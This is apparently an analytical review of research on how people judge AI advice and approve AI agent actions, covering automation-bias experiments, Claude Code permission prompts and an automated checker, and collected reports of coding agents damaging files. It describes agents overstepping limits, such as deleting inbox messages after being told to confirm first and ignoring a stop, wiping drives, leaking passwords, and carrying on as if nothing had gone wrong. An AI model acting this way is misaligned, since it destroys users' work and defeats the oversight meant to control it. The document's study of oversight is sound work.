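Sim and colleagues' study suggests that people can miss a lot in their own work. After each chat, the supporters watched a recording of it and talked through their decisions. From these accounts, Sim and colleagues describe the supporters as having avoided giving advice. But six mental health professionals then reviewed the same sessions and repeatedly pointed out advice that came too early and signs of distress that the supporters had missed.

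Part of this disagreement is about standards, since peer supporters draw on their own experience and treat the client as an equal, and so may defend a reply that a clinician would mark down. Different standards don't explain missed distress as easily. The professionals were judging the supporters' replies in general, not only those based on suggestions, so their criticism does not show that the software caused the problems. But it suggests that people can describe their own decisions sincerely and still leave out serious errors, even with the recording on the screen.

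The same gap affects what workers say about prompts. Suppose a worker receives 20 wrong prompts in a week, recognises 8 of them as wrong and rejects those, but follows the other 12. The worker can truthfully say that they reject every prompt they know to be wrong, although they followed 60% of the wrong ones. Surveying 3,000 such workers would not reveal the wrong prompts they followed without noticing. Workers can also remember a good prompt as a bad one, as some workers in India may have done.

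## Laboratory experiments with wrong advice and supplied words

Planting mistakes in advice is the most direct test of judgement, because the experimenter can count everyone who follows a mistake, including those who never notice it. The experimenter decides in advance which advice is wrong and how often it appears. With usage logs, someone first has to find the wrong suggestions, and reviewers may disagree about which they are, as they seem to have done at Penda. Giving one group correct advice and another group wrong advice about the same case shows how far their answers depend on the advice. A third group, given no advice, shows what people would have answered anyway.

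Few experiments have all of these groups, but a simpler design also works. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students received eight AI suggestions about their written proposals, four sound and four flawed, in mixed order. A student who accepted or rejected all eight would be right only half the time, so students had to tell the sound suggestions from the flawed ones to do better.

The drawback is that the experimenter also chooses what kind of mistake to plant. Real systems may make subtler mistakes, or make them so rarely that people stop looking. Some researchers therefore use the mistakes that a working system makes on its own, which are more realistic, but there are usually few of them.

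### Errors that are easy or hard to see

The kind of mistake matters a great deal. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one category of emissions, supposedly from an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistake language models had made on similar tables. Participants saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those seven figures were wrong.

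People caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit in the figure. They caught about 77% when the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Because the same people followed between 18% and 69% of wrong figures, depending on the type of mistake, a single rate of over-reliance reflects the mix of errors as much as the people.

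If the seven tables contained one error of each type, participants accepted about a third of the wrong figures and two-thirds of the right ones, a difference of roughly 34 percentage points. Overall, they judged about 67% of the figures correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure.

Nobody in the experiment worked without suggestions, so some of the missed errors may reflect the difficulty of the tables rather than deference to the AI. One figure was right, but only 21% of people accepted it, because confirming it required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

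Beck and colleagues also made rejection harder for half of the participants, who had to type in the correct figure whenever they said a figure was wrong. These participants let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and there was no difference in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

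The rule for heeding alerts predicts this result when refusing takes time, because the delay makes people more willing to accept both right and wrong prompts. Having to supply the figure may also have helped some participants, because they had to find the right number in the table and would sometimes have found that it was already on the screen. Even so, the trade-off is a bad one wherever a missed error does much more harm than a needless rejection.

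Two other changes made no clear difference. One was a small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants. The other was making the first three figures all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, noticing a failure should make people check more. Either participants did not notice enough of the early errors, or three tables were too few to change their habits.

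Some participants had completed a survey about AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. A general inclination to reject figures improves accuracy when four out of seven are wrong, as they were here, but could easily lower it with a system that is right 95% of the time. The result therefore does not necessarily mean that companies should choose sceptics to check AI output.

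Planting wrong advice tests only for errors of commission, in which people accept something wrong. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) found omissions too. Experts labelled medical terms in text, some with software that had already suggested most of the labels. Those with suggestions coped fairly well with wrong ones but took less initiative in finding what the software had missed. Every expert without suggestions marked the term "RV thrombus", a clot in the heart, but only 46% of those with suggestions did. Yet in the exit survey, experts thought they had been more thorough with the software's help.

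### When the advice comes with a source

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sources make wrong advice easier to spot. In the study, 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physician saw the choice made by software that used the language model Llama-4 Scout, along with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. The physician rated whether each passage supported the software's answer, and could then change their own. The software's wrong answers were its own mistakes.

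Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply the following breakdown of the 736 decisions.

| Before the physician saw the advice | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and software both right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician wrong, software right | 171 | 110 (64.3%) |
| Physician right, software wrong | 48 | 31 (64.6%) |
| Physician and software both wrong | 44 | 0 |

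The two percentages are how often the physicians adopted correct advice and how often they resisted incorrect advice. They add up to 129%. Switching at random would give 100%, so the physicians were using judgement about when to defer.

They would still have scored higher by copying the software, which was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%). They lost 61 answers through under-reliance, by sticking with their own mistakes, and 17 through over-reliance, by giving up a correct answer for a wrong one. The software was given the full text of each question, which contained everything relevant. The comparison would be less favourable to it in a clinic, where the physician can also see the patient.

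Every physician answered twice, so a second look could have improved some answers without any advice. This effect seems to have been small, because no physician corrected their answer in the 44 cases where both their first answer and the advice were wrong. However, the wrong advice may have discouraged them from looking for another answer.

When physicians thought that at least one of the passages supported the software's answer, they were much more likely to adopt correct advice but also much less likely to resist incorrect advice.

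| Physician's view of the cited passages | Adopted correct advice | Resisted incorrect advice | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 112% |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 126% |

With apparent support, physicians switched to the software's answer in 77% of cases when it was right and 65% when it was wrong. They followed the advice more but seem to have distinguished less between good and bad advice. The 65% figure is based on only 23 wrong answers, so the true rate at which physicians resisted wrong answers could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%.

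Chanda and colleagues did not vary the passages at random, so the table does not prove that citations caused the deference. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the software's answer. A physician who already found that answer convincing might have read the passage more generously and then switched to it, even if the passage had no effect on the decision. An experiment could settle this by attaching relevant, irrelevant and contradictory passages to the same answers.

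Trusting apparent support was also reasonable on average. In the 144 supported cases where either the physician or the software was right, but not both, the software was right 121 times. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct. In the other 23 cases, most physicians ended up with the wrong answer even though they had looked at the evidence.

This weakens the case for relying on a button that opens the source. The physicians had one to two minutes per question, and software had highlighted the relevant sentences. A worker with a customer on the line would have less time to notice that a passage is on the right subject but does not answer the question.

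### What a rate of 7% leaves out

In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 35% rate at which physicians failed to resist wrong advice, because the two have different denominators. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Counted the same way, the physicians' 17 lost answers out of 736 come to about 2%. The 7% measures how often this error occurred across all assessments, not how readily experts gave way when the AI was wrong.

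Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. Correct AI advice fixed 29 wrong judgements, while wrong advice made 38 correct judgements wrong. The experts' estimates still moved closer to the truth on average, so average accuracy can improve even when more of the decisions that matter to patients are wrong.

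The AI may not have caused all 67 changes, because someone who first says 27% might say 23% on a second look without any advice. A group that estimated twice without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

For half of the images, the experts had a 10-second countdown. They gave up a correct judgement in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, their final estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues reported this difference without testing it, because there were too few cases for a reliable test. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a P value of about 0.2, so chance could well explain the difference.

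The evidence that time pressure moved experts towards the AI is firmer. Across all the assessments, their reliance on it, measured from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Moving further towards a bad estimate makes the resulting error larger, which gives some reason to believe the pattern in the 38 cases.

### Messages ready to send

Those experiments set one problem at a time, but people in a conversation have to keep up with it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) studied suggested wording in live group chats. Strangers in groups of three or four discussed a contested political topic for four three-minute rounds, and could change groups between rounds. Whenever someone posted a message, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested a new message for each of the others to send. For some participants,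 it argued firmly for the opinion they had given in a survey. For others, it kept to their opinion but also acknowledged the rest of the group's views.

The software wrote 45.1% of all messages in the first condition and 37.0% in the second. People sent 96.3% of the suggestions they used without changing a word. They wrote fewer messages of their own than people without the software.

These shares overstate how much a typical participant relied on the suggestions, because the heaviest users also posted the most. More than 70% of participants used suggestions for fewer than half of their messages. In the first condition 18.1% used none, and in the second 25.5% did.

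The peer supporters in Singapore, who had half an hour with a simulated client in distress, used 36 suggestions and sent only 6 of them unedited. In the group chats, participants were anonymous and a newer suggestion soon replaced the old one. At Alibaba, where workers answered real customers, about four-fifths of the chats in which a worker used a suggestion included at least one sent unedited. How much people edit seems to depend heavily on the setting, so none of these rates describes a general human tendency.

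An unedited message also doesn't show that the sender failed to judge it. The software built each message around the participant's own opinion, and many participants may have read it and agreed. Huq and colleagues planted no errors, and a political message has no correct version, so the experiment measures only adherence.

With the conciliatory suggestions, people became more positive even in the messages they wrote themselves, and the groups became less divided by opinion. In May 2026 the researchers added participants who saw, in the same place on the screen, only a written instruction to acknowledge others' points and use a cooperative tone. The instruction had no detectable effect on how people sorted themselves into groups. These participants took part months after the others, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one. Still, it suggests that a ready-to-send sentence can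 change a conversation more than advice about how to speak, even though people are free to ignore both.

### Speaking someone else's words

In 1977 Stanley Milgram, an American psychologist already famous for experiments in which people obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, had students try a more extreme arrangement. One student spoke by radio into another's earpiece, and the second repeated the words aloud in a conversation. Milgram called the person who repeated the words a "cyranoid", after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which a poet supplies a handsome soldier with words to woo the woman they both love.

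Milgram then tested cyranoids on people who did not know about the earpiece. According to *Voices off* (Holmes and Pick, 2019), apparently none of them worked out what was happening. A surviving video shows a woman repeating Milgram's words in a slow, clipped and oddly timed voice, but the people talking to her give no sign of suspicion. In other trials, Milgram supplied 11- and 12-year-old children with answers while teachers interviewed them, and the teachers also noticed nothing.

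Milgram died in 1984 without formally publishing this research, and psychologists largely forgot it until Corti took it up again. In *Revisiting Milgram's cyranoid method* (2014), Corti and Alex Gillespie of the London School of Economics repeated two of the pilots. Listeners took the speaker for one independent person, even when a child spoke an adult's words. Corti continued this work in *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (2015).

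Corti and Gillespie then replaced the hidden person with a chatbot and called the result an "echoborg". In one experiment in *A truly human interface* (2015), 41 people each talked for ten minutes with somebody they believed to be another participant, but the replies came from one of three chatbots. Of the 21 people who read the replies on a screen, 14 said afterwards that they seemed to have been talking to a computer. The other 20 sat opposite a woman who repeated the chatbot's words, and only 3 of them said so.

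The listeners noticed that something was odd. Of the 20 who met the woman, 15 suspected that she was acting or following a script, and the 20 as a group felt less comfortable than those who read the replies. But they attributed the oddness to the woman herself. In another of the experiments, participants knew that their partner might be passing on a chatbot's words, yet 22 of the 28 who faced a human speaker decided that she was only imitating a chatbot, compared with 11 of the 30 who read text.

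The chatbots of 2015 often failed to follow the conversation, and their replies took about four to six seconds to reach the listener. Current language models converse far better, so a listener today would probably notice fewer signs of a machine. Callers are therefore unlikely to realise that a worker is reading out a machine's mistake, though a telephone call, with a voice but no face, falls between the two conditions that Corti and Gillespie compared.

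The echoborg experiments don't show that people willingly give up their own judgement, because the speakers were trained assistants whose job was to repeat whatever they heard. The researchers studied the listener, whereas Milgram's shock experiments measured whether people obeyed. To measure willingness, researchers would have to let speakers depart from the supplied words, plant some false or harmful lines, and count how many the speakers said anyway.

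The technique shows that fluent speech requires very little judgement. Practised speakers can repeat words within a few hundred milliseconds of hearing them, while attending to another task, so they start a sentence before they know how it ends. A worker who gives a suggested answer smoothly and naturally may therefore have thought about it carefully or hardly at all, and a recording of the call would not show which.

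### Advice that arrives before an answer

The physicians resisted wrong advice partly because they already had their own answers. In a live call, the card may appear before the worker has formed one. Yan's trainee teachers coped better with misleading recommendations when they answered first, so 64.6% is probably too high for workers who see equally persuasive advice immediately. But a dispatcher who hears the patient talking could resist a false alert more easily than a physician could resist a plausible answer to an exam question.

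The physicians' results should transfer better to Penda's clinics, where the diagnosis comes before the software's comment, than to suggested replies in a chat.

Participants in the annotation study saw the AI's figure from the start, so the results do not depend on their having first given an answer of their own. The finding about effort plausibly extends to live work, where rejecting a prompt often means searching, typing or going back through a form while the customer waits. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. With only a few seconds, they would probably have caught fewer errors, especially those that required them to apply a rule. A worker with that little time may notice a wrong digit in an address the caller has just given, but miss that a suggested refund breaks company policy.

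The pathology experiment falls in between. The experts gave their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's, and few are likely to have remembered 20 percentages for that long. That and the 10-second limit make the shift towards the AI under time pressure one of the more relevant findings for live calls, though its effect on the worst errors is uncertain.

The group chats came closest to the pace of live work, and workers are likely to send messages unedited wherever they can accept them with one click. It is unknown how many harmful messages would get through, because the participants, unlike workers, had no employer or customer to answer to.

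Like the annotators, people who get a permission prompt from an AI agent usually have to say yes or no without first working out an answer. Researchers have tested such approvals directly by planting dangerous commands among the actions agents propose.

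## How often people stop harmful actions by AI agents

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's own computer. Before it runs a project's tests, it stops and shows a permission prompt. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, the prompt contains a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and the question "Do you want to proceed?"

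### What one click allows

"Yes" runs the command once. Another option runs it and saves a rule that lets commands starting with the same words run without a prompt in later sessions on that project. A third option, which appears only on some prompts, hands future approvals to an automated checker. "No" normally stops the agent until the person tells it what to do next, but if the person types a reason with the refusal, the agent receives it and continues. A useful refusal takes more effort than an approval because the person has to type a sentence instead of pressing one key, just as the annotators had to type in a corrected figure.

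Claude Code does not ask about everything. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder or searching a file, run without a prompt.

The program around the language model enforces the prompt, so the model cannot simply skip it, but the model can ignore an instruction written in ordinary words. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

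A permission prompt is more like an instruction than like any other prompt that live assistants give. But an approved command runs at once, whereas a worker who accepts a bad suggestion on a call still has to say it aloud and may notice the mistake while doing so.

### What an approval rate of 97% leaves open

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and said that so much clicking leads to approval fatigue. Anthropic thinks the newer figure suggests that many users approve by reflex.

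The approval rate is a form of adherence, so it doesn't show how well people distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. If at least 97% of requests are harmless, a person who judged every one perfectly would also approve at least 97%. In 1,000 requests, a 97% approval rate means 30 refusals. If 5 of the requests are dangerous, those refusals could include all 5 or none.

The share of actions that are harmless may well exceed 97%. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated nearly a million actions by agents that outside customers had built on Anthropic's models. It classed only 0.8% as irreversible, including actions as ordinary as emailing a customer. The risky share could be higher among Claude Code's prompts, which leave out the safest commands, and reversible actions can also be harmful. Still, these figures don't imply that a good reviewer would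 refuse more than 3%.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, but people can reject a safe plan because they would prefer another approach. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan gives people more of these common reasons to object than a single command does, so the gap between 39% for plans and 3% for commands doesn't necessarily mean that people read commands less carefully.

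The 97% also excludes actions that never produced a prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. About 62% of users have either used that setting or told the software not to ask again about a command.

People become more likely to skip approval as they gain experience. In Anthropic's earlier usage data, newer users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This could be a better use of attention when the agent is taking a poor approach, but interrupting the agent after it has sent a password to a stranger is too late to prevent the harm.

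### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out whether people refuse the right requests. The testers took part in a coding study in a specially built test environment, and they knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

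Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, so the over-reliance rate was about 86%. Allowing for sampling error, the underlying refusal rate is probably between about 12% and 16%. The testers' discrimination was under 14 percentage points even if they approved every harmless request, and about 11 points if they approved harmless requests about as often as Claude Code's users approve requests in general.

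The table returns to the 1,000 requests, 5 of them dangerous, and compares three people who each refuse 30.

| How the person decides | Harmless requests refused, of 995 | Dangerous requests refused, of 5 | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots every dangerous request | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Refuses dangerous requests at the testers' average rate | 29.3 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Refuses at random | 29.85 | 0.15 | 4.85 |

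All three approve 97% of requests. The average tester would let through about 4.3 of the 5 dangerous ones, only slightly fewer than someone refusing at random.

Because each tester saw only one planted command, the average could mean that about one person in seven reads every request and the rest read none, or that everyone reads about one request in seven. In the first case, 13.6% of people would stop all five dangerous requests, while in the second hardly anyone would. A company choosing who should supervise its agents could find out which is closer to the truth by planting several commands in each person's sessions.

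Careful reading could still be worth the time, but only if the reader can see the danger. If checking a request properly takes 10 seconds, checking 1,000 takes 2 hours and 47 minutes. A person who finds all 5 dangerous requests spends about 33 minutes for each one found, which is far less than a lost day's work. A person who finds only 13.6% of them spends about four hours for each one found.

### How much of this is fatigue

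Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By then, they refused dangerous commands hardly more often than Claude Code's users refuse requests of any kind.

Approval fatigue could produce this pattern, but so could differences between testers. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts in the same time, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. A refusal can also stop the agent, which would leave people who refuse often with fewer prompts. The decline would be stronger evidence of fatigue if each tester had seen the planted command at a randomly chosen point and all testers had answered the same total number of prompts. Anthropic's article does not describe such a design.

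Fatigue would explain only a small part of the problem, even if it caused the whole decline. If people kept stopping dangerous requests at the early rate of 17%, a person would still approve 4.15 of the 5, compared with 4.3 at the average rate. Most testers were already approving dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts. They may have brought the habit from earlier work or not understood the command, and shorter sessions would not fix either problem.

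### Whether the testers resemble real users

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command, and they may reasonably have assumed that the organisers had made everything safe. A programmer who approves such a command at work may lose a week of code. The test may therefore understate how often people protect their own files.

But the test could also overstate how often people stop harmful actions in real use, because people who know they are under evaluation tend to take more care and the planted command was clearly dangerous. Real harmful requests can look much more reasonable. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user would have a good reason to refuse that request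 only if they noticed that the job was somebody else's. Beck and colleagues' annotators missed far more errors when they had to apply a rule to spot them, so people may do worse on requests like this one than on an obviously destructive command.

Anthropic also had a reason to want a low figure, because it published the test while announcing that an automated checker would replace permission prompts as the default for most of its subscribers. The checker is a language model that reviews the agent's proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the planted commands (937 of 1,053).

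A high blocking rate proves little by itself, because a checker that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's article does not give a false-block rate for the same sessions. But Anthropic reported in its earlier article that the checker wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff.

The testers added very little to the checker, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed (5.2%). They refused 137 of the 937 that it blocked (14.6%), and the difference is too large to be explained by chance. The commands that the checker missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

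A careful expert may still be useful despite this result. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its earlier article, it called switching to the checker "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the checker still missed 11% of the planted commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, especially its claim to have stopped attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

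Ting Yan's experiment is the nearest independent comparison. In one group, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant over an imaginary day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants refused 59.6% of these and approved 94.1% of the actions that the task required. Their discrimination, the difference between the refusal rates for the two kinds of action, was about 54 points, which is several times the highest that Anthropic's testers could have achieved.

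The two results don't contradict each other, because the second task was easier in several ways. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and the session took only about 11 minutes. Participants had nothing to do but supervise the assistant, whereas a programmer has to interrupt other work to answer a prompt. The actions were also milder. For example, 30 of the 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. The comparison does show that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human supervision.

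### Developers' accounts of their own care

Developers say they are more careful than the planted command in Anthropic's test suggests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed, and 20.6% said they approved by default. If the same share of people in Anthropic's test had read carefully and refused the command, the refusal rate would have been at least 48%.

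The samples differ, and people may read more carefully on their own projects. But the practitioners also said it was hard to keep reading the requests. One said that paying attention to each request "really is exhausting". Another said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. One third of the people surveyed said they had become less careful over time.

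About 77% said they checked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Saving attention for risky requests is a sensible way to handle hundreds of mostly harmless prompts. But these reports are hard to reconcile with the planted-command test, where a clearly dangerous command should have prompted a closer check. The approach may fail at the first glance, because people who are skimming have to notice that a request is unusual before they decide to read it properly.

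Reading a request closely also may not be enough to catch a harmful action. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents on a series of tasks. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed level from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. These people were checking completed work rather than approving commands, but a developer who reads a request closely could also wrongly believe they had checked it.

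Developers who carefully review their agents' code do not seem to take more care when approving actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could explain the difference. Code can be inspected later, but a command may delete a file or send data elsewhere without leaving a trace in the code.

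Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or stop operations, also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven kinds of action.

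These are associations in a survey, and approving without close review is not always a mistake. The developers did it least for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and most for access to the internet and connected tools (36%), which again suggests that they review riskier requests more closely. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because the respondents had finished too fast.

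Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve requests involving sensitive files, personal data, changes to live systems or destructive commands. These developers may simply be more cautious. Wu and colleagues suggest that the comparison also gives them something concrete to check, which a command alone often does not.

### Harm in real sessions

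Anthropic also looked for actual harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only sessions from accounts that allow such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated checker.

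This comparison uses real work, which the planted-command study could not, but users chose their own approval method. Programmers may keep manual approval for their most delicate systems, where any mistake is serious. In that case, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods stopped the same share of dangerous actions. People who trust the checker may also be better at giving clear instructions.

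The percentage of flagged sessions that contain serious harm also doesn't show which type of session causes more harm overall. Suppose there are 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 automated ones. The safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, and 6.3% of those, or 63, contain serious harm. They flag 3,000 automated sessions, and 2.4% of those, or 72, contain serious harm. The rate among flagged sessions is less than half as high for automated sessions, but they account for slightly more harm overall. These counts are invented, but Anthropic's percentages are consistent with them, and ruling them out would require the number of sessions of each type and the share flagged.

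The 6.3% also doesn't measure how often people approved something harmful, because a session with manual approval can include commands that ran under a saved rule without a prompt. Randomly assigning users to one method or the other and counting harm in every session would give a much clearer answer.

### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints show in more detail how approval fails. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm to somebody, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

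The agents had wiped entire drives, overwritten source files and leaked passwords. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. The harm was not always obvious at the time. In most reports that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

Failures of human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt lacked the information the user needed to judge the action, with some reports in both groups. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports and failures in the surrounding software to 218, again with overlaps, so failures of human review were often one cause among several.

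People often turned on automatic approval to get a job done. One user turned off deletion protection in the coding tool Cursor so that the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The uninformative prompts were a different problem, since the user did get a chance to refuse. In one example, a user asks OpenAI's agent Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex asks for permission to run a dense script that checks whether the file exists, makes the change and searches the result. A short command can reveal even less: "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show.

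These counts cannot show how often people stop harmful actions. Nobody knows how many sessions there were in total, including those that didn't lead to one of the 290 reports, and a user who refuses a dangerous command has no damage to report. The reports probably miss many cases like those in Anthropic's test, because someone who approved a plainly destructive command has little reason to complain about it in public.

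Telling users to pay more attention would probably have prevented only some of the damage. Users who had switched on automatic approval had no prompt to read, and those who were asked to approve an opaque command needed to see which files it would change.

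## Experiments that change how people approve AI actions

Researchers have tried to improve how people approve AI actions by showing more of the agent's work, letting people set rules in advance, describing consequences instead of commands, and choosing better moments to ask. They tested all four methods on people, but in short sessions with little or nothing at stake.

### Showing more of the agent's work

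*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and logs each step with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

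The second study compared three summaries of finished work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements plus the assumptions the agent had made. The summaries covered different questions, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a plan easy to follow, but an agent can still carry out one step of a sensible plan badly.

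For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full log and linked the two. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with four answers shown in the old interface and four in the new one. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Accuracy rose only from 35 of 48 judgements (72.9%) to 37 of 48 (77.1%).

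The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small gain did not come from catching more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the old interface.

People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. This comparison rests on only 11 answers per interface, but the difference may arise because the checklist showed a green tick for any requirement the agent wrongly classed as met. The physicians resisted wrong advice less often when a cited passage seemed to support it, perhaps because the passage reassured them in a similar way.

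The study was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Still, the result fits five earlier studies with 731 people in total, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

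### Deciding in advance

People can avoid many separate decisions by making a few general ones in advance. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules cover every script in a language such as Python, so they allow almost anything.

Ting Yan tested whether people would protect themselves better with plain-language rules. The 34 people described earlier, who decided on all 18 actions one at a time, blocked 59.6% of the seven actions nobody had requested. Another 35 people supervised the same simulated day but first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

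The group with rules blocked 39.6% of the unrequested actions, which after statistical adjustment was 20.1 percentage points less than the group without rules (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which leaves the decision until the action comes up.

| Rule that applied | Unrequested actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
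| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

People therefore approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran.

"Ask" was an understandable choice, because "never" in every category would have blocked six of the 11 actions that the task required, such as booking a ride to the airport, as well as all seven unrequested actions. Choosing "never" for private information alone would not have interfered with the task, which required neither of the actions in that category. But people couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for private information. Of those 23, 15 then let the assistant read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages.

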